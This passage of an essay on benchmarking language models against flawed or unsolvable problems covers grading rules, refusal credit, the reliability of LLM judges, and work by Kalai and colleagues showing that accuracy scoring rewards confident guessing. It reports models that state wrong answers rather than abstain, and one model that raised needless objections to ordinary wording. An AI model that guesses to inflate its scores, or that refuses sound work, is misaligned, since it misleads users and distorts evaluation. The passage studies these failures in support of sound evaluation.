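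The models, all from early 2025 or before, did very badly on the no-solution text problems. OpenAI's o1 was right in 22 of 160 attempts (14%), five at each problem, and DeepSeek-R1 in 5 (3%). Five of the nine models the researchers highlight scored under 10%. The models did much better on the other altered problems, where DeepSeek-R1's scores work out to about 28%.

The researchers told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and should be read literally, to test whether the models had taken the altered words for typing errors and answered the question they thought the user had meant. This raised GPT-4.5's score on the no-solution problems from 13% to 31%, and adding a worked example of a no-solution problem raised it to 58%. DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11% with both. Mistaking the alterations for typing errors may therefore explain some of GPT-4.5's failures but few of DeepSeek-R1's.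 The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the original problems from 82% to 44%, partly because the model started objecting to ordinary words. When asked whether a coin game was fair, for example, it replied that the problem did not define "fair".

RoR-Bench uses children's puzzles, while Soohak tests the same ability on advanced mathematics. Soohak's 99 flawed problems come from submissions that Son and colleagues rejected during quality control for contradictions, missing assumptions or answers that were not unique. The flaws are therefore contributors' real mistakes, which makes them more natural than flaws planted for a test.

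Soohak's grading rule is stricter than SQuAD's. To earn credit, a response has to indicate that the problem has no well-defined answer as written, ideally with a brief explanation. Soohak marks a refusal that doesn't engage with the mathematics, such as "This is too hard for me", as wrong. A model could give the same refusal to a sound problem, so it isn't evidence that the model found a flaw in this one. Whether an honest "I don't know" deserves partial credit is a separate question.

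No tested model diagnosed half of the flawed problems on average, and skill at solving sound problems was a poor guide to skill at diagnosing flawed ones:

| Model | Research-level problems solved | Flawed problems diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% |

More computation helped with solving problems but not reliably with diagnosing flawed ones. When Son and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a higher reasoning setting and a longer limit, the share of research-level problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 19% to 30%, while the share of flawed problems it diagnosed at least once fell from 61% to 56%. The diagnosis scores are hard to compare with human performance because the 25 people in the study's human comparison attempted only sound problems.

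If evaluators grade the diagnosis of a flawed problem like any other answer, they can combine sound and flawed problems into one score, as Son and colleagues do. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5 by 62.4 to 61.2 on the average of Soohak's research-level problems and an easier companion set, with a problem counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. When the flawed problems are added as a third set with equal weight, GPT-5 leads by 61.3 to 58.4.

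A total of this kind depends heavily on how the questions are weighted. If each of Soohak's 439 problems counts equally, Grok 4.1 Fast beats GLM-5 on average accuracy, 22% to 19%. If the research-level and flawed sets each count for half, GLM-5 wins, 30% to 27%. An evaluator who treats "unsolvable" as an ordinary answer must still decide how many unsolvable questions to include, and publishing only the total hides that decision.

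### Newer models

The best models of late 2026 do far better, at least in engineering. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tests models on problems about steel beams loaded beyond collapse and turbine disks spun beyond the speed at which they burst. Such a beam or disk has no state to calculate, so any number a model gives for it is made up. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 flawed problems, and GPT-6-Astra rejected 69. None of the three rejected any of the 70 sound problems. Some of the flawed loads and speeds exceeded the limit by only 0.01%.

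Other recent models did badly on the same beams. Of 20 flawed beam problems, Claude Opus 5 rejected 1, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 2, and Gemini 4 Argon rejected 3, although 15 of Argon's 17 failures were calls that returned no answer. All three could calculate the collapse load accurately when asked for it separately. A single run can also give an unreliable score. In Yang and Wang's earlier engineering study, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same 30 flawed problems in three runs, but only 12 in a later run.

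These results don't show that the same models would do as well on Soohak. A model can find the engineering flaws by comparing a stated value with a limit it can calculate, and the prompt offers "cannot solve" as a possible status. The researchers also accept a rejection without a reason. Requiring one would have made almost no difference to thirteen of the fourteen models in the earlier study, because 275 of their 279 rejections named the planted flaw. The other model, gpt-oss-120b, never gave a reason for its rejections, so its score would have dropped from 10 out of 30 to zero.

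### When a correct response doesn't match the key

A model could answer the "some boxes" question with "12*n* − 6, where *n* is the number of boxes." This answer is correct and shows that the number of boxes is unknown, but it contains none of the words a grader might look for. The 2024 version of *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* describes a grading procedure that starts by searching the response for expressions such as "unreasonable". Such a search would miss both the formula and "the problem does not say how many boxes she bought". It would also match "it is not unreasonable to assume that she bought 3", which doesn't identify the missing information.

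The rules behind SQuAD 2.0, Soohak and the engineering tests treat several plausible responses differently:

| Response to the "some boxes" question | Blank only (SQuAD 2.0) | Stated diagnosis (Soohak) | "Cannot solve" or withheld answer (engineering tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "18" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| "I don't know." | Right if the grader reads it as a blank | Wrong | Right |
| "The number of boxes is missing." | Right if the grader reads it as a blank | Right | Right |
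| "12*n* − 6, where *n* is the number of boxes." | Wrong | Unclear | Depends on the status |
| "The number of boxes is missing; assuming 3, she has 30 left." | Wrong | Unclear | Depends on the status |

A language model judge solves much of the wording problem because it can recognize a paraphrase, but it may make the same mistakes as the models it grades. Yan and colleagues found that their judge, GPT-4o, sometimes questioned the problem instead of marking the response, even when given the correct answer. They had to tell it that the problems and answers were absolutely correct and that it must not question them.

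A judge with those instructions can't recognize a good objection to the answer key. When the researchers tried an English translation of the problem about the two cars that never meet, GPT-4.5 pointed out that cars "traveling in opposite directions" might be heading towards each other, one going east and the other west. The benchmark is in Chinese, so this ambiguity didn't affect its scores, but if an evaluator had used the translation, the same judge would probably have marked a reasonable response wrong.

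Sometimes only one part of a problem is unsolvable. The beam problems in Yang and Wang's second study ask for four quantities, and three of them have correct values even when the load is more than the beam can carry. If the whole problem has a single status, a model can reject the impossible quantity only by withholding the three correct answers. Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 flawed beams in that format. When each quantity had its own status, it rejected 14, and each time it declined only the impossible quantity and got the others right. However, just rewording the instructions had already raised the count to 10, and separate statuses brought no consistent gain on new problems. They are still a fairer way to mark, because the key then labels only the impossible quantity as unsolvable.

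### Answers under a declared assumption

One problem in Yang and Wang's earlier study describes a beam resting on a bed that can push up but can't pull down. The other data imply that the left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but the problem includes a gauge reading that puts it 2.84 mm lower. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, set the gauge reading aside, solved the rest and marked the problem "solved". An engineer might well do the same and explain it in a covering note. Yang and Wang count the reply as a failure to reject, because software that reads only the status would treat the problem as solved.

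The choice of rule affects the scores. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together rejected 87% of the flawed problems, and crediting their 11 replies of this kind would raise the figure to 99%. The higher figure is better for an evaluator who wants to know whether a human reader would be warned, but 87% is better if software will act on the status. Even software that reads more than the status could easily miss the warning, because five of the 11 replies explained the correction only in the text outside the structured part.

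Crediting every mention of a flaw would be too generous, as the older Opus 4.8's replies show. It rejected 7 of the 30 flawed problems and stated the flaw in 8 more. In 5 of those 8, it contradicted itself by giving numbers for the impossible state, such as the bending moment left in a beam after a load the beam could never have carried. Its score is 23% if only rejections count, at most 33% if answers to a corrected problem also count, and 50% if any statement of the flaw is enough.

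Soohak's wording doesn't settle whether an answer given under a stated assumption should get credit. A response fails if it gives an answer "as though the item were well-posed", and a model that first says what is missing hasn't done that. A sensible rule would credit the answer if the response says that the problem as written has no determinate answer and states an assumption that removes the flaw. "Assuming she bought 3 boxes, she has 30 left" can meet these conditions and still repeat the answer to the original question. An evaluator who is also testing for recitation should record the repeat separately, since the assumed 3 may well have come from memory.

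### Accepted responses, rubrics and checks on the judge

For a multiple-choice test, a short list of accepted responses is usually enough. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) accepts either the letter of the "none of the above" option or any similar phrase in the stated answer, and tells the judge to ignore the reasoning. For open questions, the list soon becomes too long because there are many ways to describe a missing number.

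A written rubric works better there. For each question, it should identify the actual flaw ("the number of boxes is not given"), so that a response can't earn credit for objecting to something else, such as the idea that pencils come in boxes. It should also set out how to mark a formula, a bare refusal, a blank and an answer under a declared assumption. Evaluators should write these rules before they read the responses, or they may fit the rules to the results. Yang and Wang settled on their categories for missed rejections after seeing where their coders disagreed, so they treat that part of the analysis as exploratory.

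Even with a rubric, people need to check the judge. Suppose that it accepts a share *t* of the responses that deserve credit and a share *f* of those that don't. A model with true accuracy *A* will then get a measured score *S* of

$$S = tA + f(1 - A), \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = \frac{S - f}{t - f}$$

If a judge has *t* = 90% and *f* = 5%, a model that correctly diagnoses half of the flawed problems will score 47.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. A model that correctly diagnoses 5% will score 9.25%, nearly twice its true rate. When scores are as low as those on RoR-Bench's no-solution problems, wrongly accepted responses distort the score more than wrongly rejected ones. To estimate *t* and *f*, people can grade samples of the responses the judge accepted and of those it rejected, then weight the results by the size of each group.

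The estimates may differ from model to model. *U-MATH* (2024), a set of university mathematics problems, comes with a second dataset for testing judges and reports judge performance separately on solutions written by Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini models. A judge that is more lenient with one model's style than with another's can change the models' ranking, so the sample should include responses from every model in the comparison.

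A second language model is a weaker check than a person. For their study of beams and disks, Yang and Wang wrote a text rule to pick out replies that state the violation. They then had a model from another family label a sample of replies without seeing the rule's labels. The labels matched on 83 of 94 replies. Among the 38 replies that the rule had classed as stating the violation, 32 matched when the quoted limits also had to be right. That is 84%, just short of the 85% they had set in advance as the minimum. No person checked either set of labels, so a mistake common to both would have gone unnoticed.

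## The case for scoring refusal as a separate outcome

A refusal is less useful than a right answer and less harmful than a wrong one, whether or not it reflects any understanding of the question. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot how many pencils Maya has left after buying 4 boxes, and the right answer is 42. If the chatbot replies 42, the teacher has what she needs. If it replies "I don't know", she has to do the sum herself, but she is no worse off than before she asked. If it replies 48, she may promise her class more pencils than there are.

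Neither of the usual scores separates refusals from answers. The pass rate gives "I don't know" the same credit as 42, and accuracy gives it the same zero as 48. Evaluators who want a separate outcome for refusals think both scores lose information a user would care about.

### ReliableMath's three outcomes

*ReliableMath* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies each response as successful, refused or failed, ranked from best to worst. A response is successful if it gives the right answer to a solvable problem or says that an unsolvable problem is unsolvable. It is refused if it says "I don't know" to either kind of problem, and failed otherwise.

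The scheme separates "unsolvable", a claim about the problem that can be false, from "I don't know", a statement about the model. A model that calls the 4-box question unsolvable has failed, just as if it had answered 48. "I don't know" gets the middle rank on every problem, whereas in Soohak it counts as wrong on flawed problems. Xue and colleagues grade only the final answer, so a model can earn full credit for "unsolvable" without identifying the flaw.

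They report two scores. Write *S* for the number of successful responses, *R* for the number of refusals and *N* for the number of problems, with subscripts for the solvable and unsolvable sets:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S_{sol}}{N_{sol}} + \frac{S_{uns}}{N_{uns}}\right), \qquad \text{Prudence} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{sol}}{N_{sol}} + \frac{R_{uns}}{N_{uns}}\right)$$

Precision here means accuracy averaged over the two sets, with "unsolvable" as the correct answer to an unsolvable question. In statistics, the term usually means the share of a test's positive results that are correct. Precision comes first when comparing models, and prudence matters only if their precision is about the same.

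The test has 313 solvable problems, ranging from school competitions to college science, and 1,102 unsolvable ones made by removing a condition or adding a contradictory one. Language models wrote and screened the unsolvable versions, and human checkers then kept about 80% of those that passed.

Each model answered under two prompts. The standard prompt is an instruction to think step by step and put the final answer in a box. The other also permits the answers "it's unsolvable" and "sorry, I don't know".

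| Model | Solvable problems right: standard prompt | With the two options | Unsolvable problems identified: standard prompt | With the two options | Unsolvable problems refused, with the two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 73.5% | 0.0% | 54.9% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.5% | 66.5% | 0.1% | 37.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 46.0% | 0.1% | 33.5% | 2.5% |
| o3-mini | 66.5% | 71.6% | 0.1% | 29.3% | 0.5% |
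| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 61.0% | 57.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Adding two sentences to the prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's score on the unsolvable problems from zero to 55% and lowered its score on the solvable ones by about one point. It also shortened the model's responses to the unsolvable problems from about 6,500 tokens (word fragments) to 4,400. The smallest models' scores barely improved.

The zeros under the standard prompt understate how often the models noticed the flaws. Xue and colleagues also used a model to judge the working. On the unsolvable problems derived from MATH, a set of school competition problems, DeepSeek-R1's working identified the flaw 58% of the time under the standard prompt. Its final answer never did, and it put an answer in the box as the prompt had instructed.

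Refusal, the middle outcome, was rare. No model refused more than 2.5% of the unsolvable problems or 0.6% of the solvable ones, even though "sorry, I don't know" was an allowed answer. DeepSeek-R1 failed on 44% of the unsolvable problems. In practice, prudence did not help distinguish these models, and ranking them by precision gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

Xue and colleagues also trained small models to use the middle outcome, refusal. They collected refusals for solvable problems that the small model had answered wrongly and for some unsolvable ones, then mixed them with successful responses from DeepSeek-R1. They kept refusals to about 12% of the mix so that the models would learn to refuse without coming to prefer it. The training improved reliability both on problems from the same sources as the training data and on problems from other sources.

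A ranking doesn't show how far apart the ranked items are. Suppose one model gets 60 problems right and 40 wrong, while another gets 58 right and refuses the other 42. If precision (here, the share of all problems answered correctly) comes first, the first model wins, unless someone decides that 60 and 58 are "about the same". Most users would want the second. To reflect that preference, an evaluator has to specify how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal.

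### How sure a model should be before it answers

Give 1 point for a right answer, *r* points for a refusal and −*L* points for a wrong answer, where *L* is the penalty. If a model's answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

$$p - L(1 - p)$$

Answering beats refusing when this is greater than *r*. Rearranging gives

$$p > \frac{r + L}{1 + L}$$

Ordinary accuracy sets *L* = 0 and *r* = 0. The right-hand side is then zero, so answering raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. With *L* = 1 and *r* = 0, the right-hand side is one half, so a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

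| Right | Refusal | Wrong | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

On this view, the first and last rows are the two extremes to avoid. A model should never refuse if refusals earn nothing and errors carry no penalty, and it should answer only when it is certain if refusals earn full credit.

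Half credit for a refusal and a penalty of 1 for an error lead to the same behaviour. Any rule of this kind can be rescaled so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal *t* = (*r* + *L*)/(1 + *L*). Rescaling changes the scores but not the ranking of the models. An evaluator who chooses *r* and *L* is therefore only deciding how sure a model should be before it answers. That depends on the use, because a wrong pencil count does little harm but a wrong drug dose could kill someone.

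When a question may be unsolvable, a model has a third option, which is to answer "unsolvable". If that earns 1 when it is right and −*L* when it is wrong, it is scored like any other answer. The model should give its best number or "unsolvable", whichever is more likely to be right, if that probability is above *t*. Otherwise it should refuse by answering "I don't know". Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that 42 is right and a 45% chance that the question is flawed. With *t* at 50%, it should refuse. If it is scored on accuracy alone, it should answer "unsolvable", even though it gives a 55% chance that the question is sound.

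The accuracy view has a weakness. Adding "unsolvable" to the answer key gives models credit for a correct diagnosis, but it doesn't stop them from guessing, because they can guess "unsolvable" too.

### What accuracy rewards in practice

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that this incentive helps to explain why models keep stating falsehoods confidently. Developers choose training data and methods partly by test scores, and most of those scores measure accuracy, which the article also calls "pass rate". An earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), compares two models with the same knowledge. The model that always guesses scores higher than the one that indicates when it is unsure.

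Two OpenAI models come close to that comparison. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, written to be hard for language models.

| SimpleQA, scoring rule not stated | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

On accuracy, o4-mini wins by 4.6 points, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. A very small penalty reverses the order. The two models tie when

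$$16.0 - 20.8L = 20.6 - 76.8L$$

which gives *L* ≈ 0.08. If a wrong answer costs even a tenth of what a right answer earns, GPT-5-mini is ahead. People can disagree about the proper penalty for a wrong date or name, but few would put it that low.

Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers earned credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered and scored 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini, so its earlier deficit had come from declining to answer. It answered an additional 62% or so of the questions and gained 5.8 percentage points. Assuming it did about as well as before on the rest, only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave in the first run.

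Few tests reward a model for declining to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks used by prominent leaderboards and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors, so "I don't know" may still score lower than a partly false answer. They think a new test for false statements would not change much as long as the tests that developers compete on still reward guessing.

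It is harder to establish how strongly those tests shape the models. The arithmetic shows the direction of the incentive, but OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, which scores lower on accuracy than an older model. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but unlike a leaderboard, they don't attach numbers to the ranking.

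### Putting the scoring rule in the prompt

If the evaluator takes off 3 points for each error without telling the model, a model that answers whenever it is 60% sure will lose points for a policy that might be sensible elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, which gives the scoring rule alongside the question. For example, a correct answer might earn 1 point, an error 0 and an abstention 0.75. The model then has the same information as a student in an exam, and the evaluator can vary the rule to see whether the model adjusts.

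They tested the idea with a simple safeguard against false answers. A model answers a question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains otherwise. The table shows the mean score on SimpleQA without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, errors cost 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
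|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard makes every model look worse under the usual scoring (the first column of results), so a developer who watches only accuracy would leave it out. But it helps every model under a stated rule, with or without a penalty.

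Abstaining never improves the score when wrong answers carry no penalty, so for that condition the researchers replaced the safeguard's last step with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points in that column therefore come from having a second try rather than from abstaining. The evidence that a stated rule makes abstaining worthwhile is in the last column.

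The difference between the starting scores in the second and last columns is the effect of the statement alone. When the researchers told the models that they would lose a point for each error, all four scored higher under that penalty, and Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But with a stated penalty of 3 or 9, every model without the safeguard had a negative score, so it would have done better to refuse all 4,326 questions. The models were much too unreliable to justify answering as often as they did.

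Kalai and colleagues concede that leaving the rule out has one advantage, because real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A teacher who types in the pencil problem won't add that each error loses 3 points. Altered questions raise a further concern, because a prompt that offers "unsolvable" as an answer hints that some of the questions may be flawed. Xue and colleagues' results show how much that hint can affect a model's answers. An evaluator should run the test without the hint to learn what a teacher would see, and with the rule stated to learn whether the model can hold back when asked. Doing both would take little extra effort.

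Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained also misses distinctions that people make in ordinary speech. "I'd guess 42, but check my arithmetic" gives both an answer and a warning. Kalai and colleagues say that tests should eventually handle such replies, but with only three categories, most graders would probably count this one as an answer.

### Half a point for rejecting a sound problem

Partial credit can also go wrong. In *VC Search*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made over 5,000 flawed versions of primary-school arithmetic problems by replacing a number with a vague word or adding a contradiction. Their method turns a problem into variables and equations, extends and corrects these one variable at a time, and uses a program to check whether a solution exists. If the program finds none, the method rejects the problem.

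To measure solving and rejecting together, they defined a Reaction Score. It gives 1 point for solving a sound problem, 1 for rejecting a flawed one and 0.5 for rejecting a sound one, on the grounds that recognizing that one can't solve a problem is a partial success. That sounds close to the view defended here, but the score has a serious flaw. On a test with equal numbers of sound and flawed problems, a program that rejects everything without reading it earns

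$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

Tian and colleagues used a balanced sample and published eight results for two small models, with and without their method. The highest is 74.08 out of 100, and all eight are below the score of the program that rejects everything. Their 7-billion-parameter model might score slightly higher than that program. In separate tests, it rejected about 75% of the flawed problems and solved 78% of the sound ones, which averages 76 before any half points.

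The break-even point explains why rejection does so well. Let *q* be the chance that a problem is flawed and *s* the chance that the model would solve it if it were sound. Rejecting earns *q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) on average, and answering earns *s*(1 − *q*). Rejecting is at least as good when

$$q \ge \frac{2s - 1}{2s + 1}$$

| Chance of solving the problem if it is sound | Rejecting is at least as good once the chance of a flaw reaches |
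|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 50% or less | 0% |

Even a model that solves every sound problem gains nothing on average by answering once the chance of a flaw reaches one third. On a balanced test, that chance is one half before the model reads the problem. A model that used this proportion would reject by default and answer only when the wording was good evidence that the problem was sound.

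The half point also reduces the penalty for rejecting sound problems. For Qwen2.5-3B with step-by-step reasoning, Tian and colleagues' method raised the rejection of flawed problems from 51% to 76% and the Reaction Score from 65.9 to 74.0. If the sample had equal numbers of flawed and sound problems, the score on the sound problems alone must have fallen from about 80.5 to 71.8, even with half credit for each one the method rejected. The combined score doesn't show this loss of almost 9 points.

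Most of the trouble comes from using one label, "reject", for two different responses. It is false to call a sound problem unsolvable, and a student who believes it will stop working on a problem she could have solved, whereas "I don't know" doesn't mislead anyone. If the half point went only to "I don't know", and "unsolvable" earned a point on flawed problems and nothing on sound ones, a program that gave the same one of these responses to every question would score 0.5 on a balanced test. This scoring assigns numbers to Xue and colleagues' ranking.

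### Whether a model refuses the right questions

Two models that refuse equally often can differ greatly in how useful their refusals are, because refusing is more useful on questions the model would have got wrong. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, measure this with a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing each question and its probability of getting that question wrong. The index is 1 if the order of the questions from least to most often refused matches their order from easiest to hardest for that model, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and negative if the model tends to refuse the questions it is more likely to get right.

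A single response doesn't reveal either probability, so Pan and colleagues run the test twice. On the first pass the model may refuse. On the second they take the questions it refused and tell it to answer them. Each question then has two yes/no results, whether the model refused it and whether its answer was wrong. The researchers treat these as cut-offs on two hidden, normally distributed quantities, find the correlation ρ between the quantities that best fits the counts, and convert it to a rank correlation:

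$$\text{Refusal Index} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}$$

Here is how that works for two invented models with 100 questions each:

| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the first pass | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong on the first pass | 30 | 30 |
| Refused on the first pass | 30 | 30 |
| Refused questions answered correctly on the second pass | 3 | 15 |
| Refusal Index | about 0.7 | about 0.1 |

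J and K have the same accuracy, the same refusal rate and the same share of attempted questions answered correctly, so no score based only on the first pass can distinguish them, however much credit it gives for refusals. But J would nearly always have got the questions it refused wrong, while K could have answered half of its refused questions correctly.

The index also changes little when a model becomes more or less cautious. Pan and colleagues used four system prompts to make models refuse more or less often on SimpleQA, and measured each score's variation as its standard deviation divided by its mean. The average was 0.08 for the Refusal Index, 0.19 for accuracy on attempted questions and 0.46 for a score that subtracts a small penalty for each attempt. Across 16 models, model family predicted the index better than model size did. High accuracy did not guarantee well-placed refusals.

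The drawback of that stability is that the index doesn't measure how often a model refuses. A model could refuse only the two or three questions it would do worst on, give hundreds of wrong answers and still have an excellent index. The index is therefore a useful addition to the shares of right, wrong and refused responses, but it can't replace them.

The index is also hard to apply to unsolvable questions, because the second pass needs a right answer to check against and a question about "some boxes" has none. When Pan and colleagues used unanswerable questions, they mixed them with an equal number of ordinary factual ones. The index for such a mixture partly measures whether the model can distinguish the two kinds, which is a different skill from recognizing the limits of its own knowledge.

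Asking again is also a simple way to find out whether a model that refuses a solvable altered question would otherwise recite the original answer. In the earlier comparison of pass rate and accuracy, Model Y refused 20 of 100 altered questions, and all 20 counted as passes. If the evaluator then insisted on a number and Y gave the original answer to 12 of those 20, its pass rate would fall from 95% to 83%.

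### Counting refusals as wrong and listing them separately

Some evaluators count a refusal as incorrect in the main score and report the number of refusals next to it. This makes sense because a person who needed a number didn't get one, and a score for completed work should reflect that. The practice also keeps every question in the denominator, so a model can't raise its accuracy by declining the hard ones. If refusals were excluded, GPT-5-mini's 43% on the questions it attempted would look far better than o4-mini's 21%, even though the two figures cover very different shares of the test.

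Nor does the evaluator have to choose a value for a refusal on everyone's behalf. A reader who sees 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and 63.2% unanswered can apply whatever penalty suits her. For some comparisons she won't need one. Model X, from the same comparison as Model Y, gave 70 right answers, 28 wrong ones and 2 refusals, while Y gave 40, 40 and 20. Y's score minus X's is

$$-30 + 18r - 12L$$

This is negative for every penalty and any refusal credit up to one point, so X is better under all these rules.

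Kalai and colleagues' objection still applies to the headline score. If a leaderboard ranks models by accuracy, a developer gains by turning refusals into guesses, and a second column will not change that unless people read it. This matters most for tests that developers compete on. In a research paper that compares a few models once, listing the three shares tells the reader more than any single number.

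### When there is no score to record

A separate outcome for refusals is only informative if it contains nothing but refusals. Sometimes the connection to the model fails, or the model answers properly but the grading program crashes or returns something unreadable. These faults in the evaluation aren't evidence that the model refused or was wrong.

Missing grades are more dangerous with three outcomes than with two. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the software fills in zero for missing grades, every grader failure counts as a refusal, and nobody can tell from the average. If refusals instead earn half credit and the software records missing grades as refusals, each grader crash gives the model half a point. A missing grade should have its own code that no calculation treats as a number.

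An evaluator can reasonably count a response as a failure if it breaks off at the length limit, because the model produced no answer under the conditions of the test. Xue and colleagues' rule does this by counting every response that is neither a success nor a refusal as a failure. If the limit was unusually tight, it is worth rerunning those questions with a higher limit and reporting both results.

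For failed calls and failed grades, the first remedy is to try again. If some remain, the evaluator can leave them out or bound the result. With *n* questions, *k* correct responses and *m* missing grades, the true accuracy lies between

$$\frac{k}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{k + m}{n}$$

Leaving out the missing cases gives *k*/(*n* − *m*), which is a fair estimate only if those cases resemble the rest. Often they don't, because long and difficult problems are more likely to time out.

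A model's score can depend heavily on how empty calls are counted. Gemini 4 Argon rejected 3 of Yang and Wang's 20 flawed beams and returned nothing for 15. Its rejection rate is 15% if the empty calls count as failures and 60% if they are left out. If all 15 would have been rejections, the rate would be 90%, so the bounds are 15% and 90%.

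## Does a refusal show that the model saw the flaw?

A model that answers "I don't know" to the question about "some boxes" may have noticed that a number is missing. It may also have found the sum too hard, or it may refuse a certain share of all questions regardless of content. The three views on scoring disagree about such refusals because a refusal deserves the same credit as a diagnosis only if the model noticed the missing number.

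Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of the unsolvable questions, and a share *g* of those refusals rest on the actual flaw. A score that credits every refusal will exceed one that credits only detected flaws by

$$r - rg = r(1 - g)$$

If *g* is close to 1, evaluators can credit refusals without reading the reasons and introduce very little error. Published values range from 0% to 99%, depending on the model and on how the researchers asked for a reason.

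### Checking the stated reason

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five open reasoning models 284 flawed problems based on competition mathematics. One asks for the value of an expression that uses the symbol ⊗ without defining it. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and, if they thought a problem was unsolvable, to write "I don't know" followed by a reason. GPT-4o wrote a reference reason for each problem, and Qwen3-32B judged whether the tested model's reason matched it.

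| Model | Flawed problems refused | Refused with the correct reason | Share of refusals with the correct reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 14.4% | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 19.4% | 92% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 33.5% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 41.9% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 48.2% | 89% |

Here *g* is about 0.9. Crediting every refusal would add six points to Qwen3-14B's score but would not change the models' ranking. On 300 flawed school-level word problems, *g* was similar, between 0.85 and 0.93.

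The test was favourable to the models, though, because the prompt asked for a reason and the judge could accept one that was only partly complete. The share of refusals with a correct reason also fell when Liu and colleagues made the models refuse more often. Their method monitors the model's internal activity for signs of an unsolvable question, then inserts an instruction to stop and write "I don't know" if any step depends on missing information. It raised refusals by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 21% to 74% and correct reasons from 19% to 62%. About 80% of the additional refusals came with the right reason, compared with 92% of the original ones.

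*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reports much lower figures for some models. Its test has about 2,900 questions from mathematics, medicine, reading comprehension and other fields, and a model gets credit for a clarification only if it refuses and then identifies what is missing. In one problem, the model has to find *x*² + *y*, but nothing defines *y*.

The rows marked "with examples" come from a separate run in which the prompt included five worked examples, one of them unanswerable.

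| Model | Sound questions refused | Flawed questions refused | Flawed questions refused with the correct reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.5% | 33.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.7% | 47.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with examples | 12.5% | 45.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.5% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, with examples | 15.0% | 66.2% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

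Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek-R1 are 5 points apart if every refusal counts, but 44 points apart if only refusals with the right reason count. On these figures, an evaluator who doesn't check the reasons would badly overrate Qwen2.5 7B.

But the row below it complicates that conclusion. With examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5 7B refused about as many flawed questions as before, but gave the correct reason in 80% of its refusals. Most likely, it had already been detecting many of the flaws without explaining them in its refusals. This isn't certain, because the examples may also have taught it to look for flaws.

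### What refusals of sound questions add

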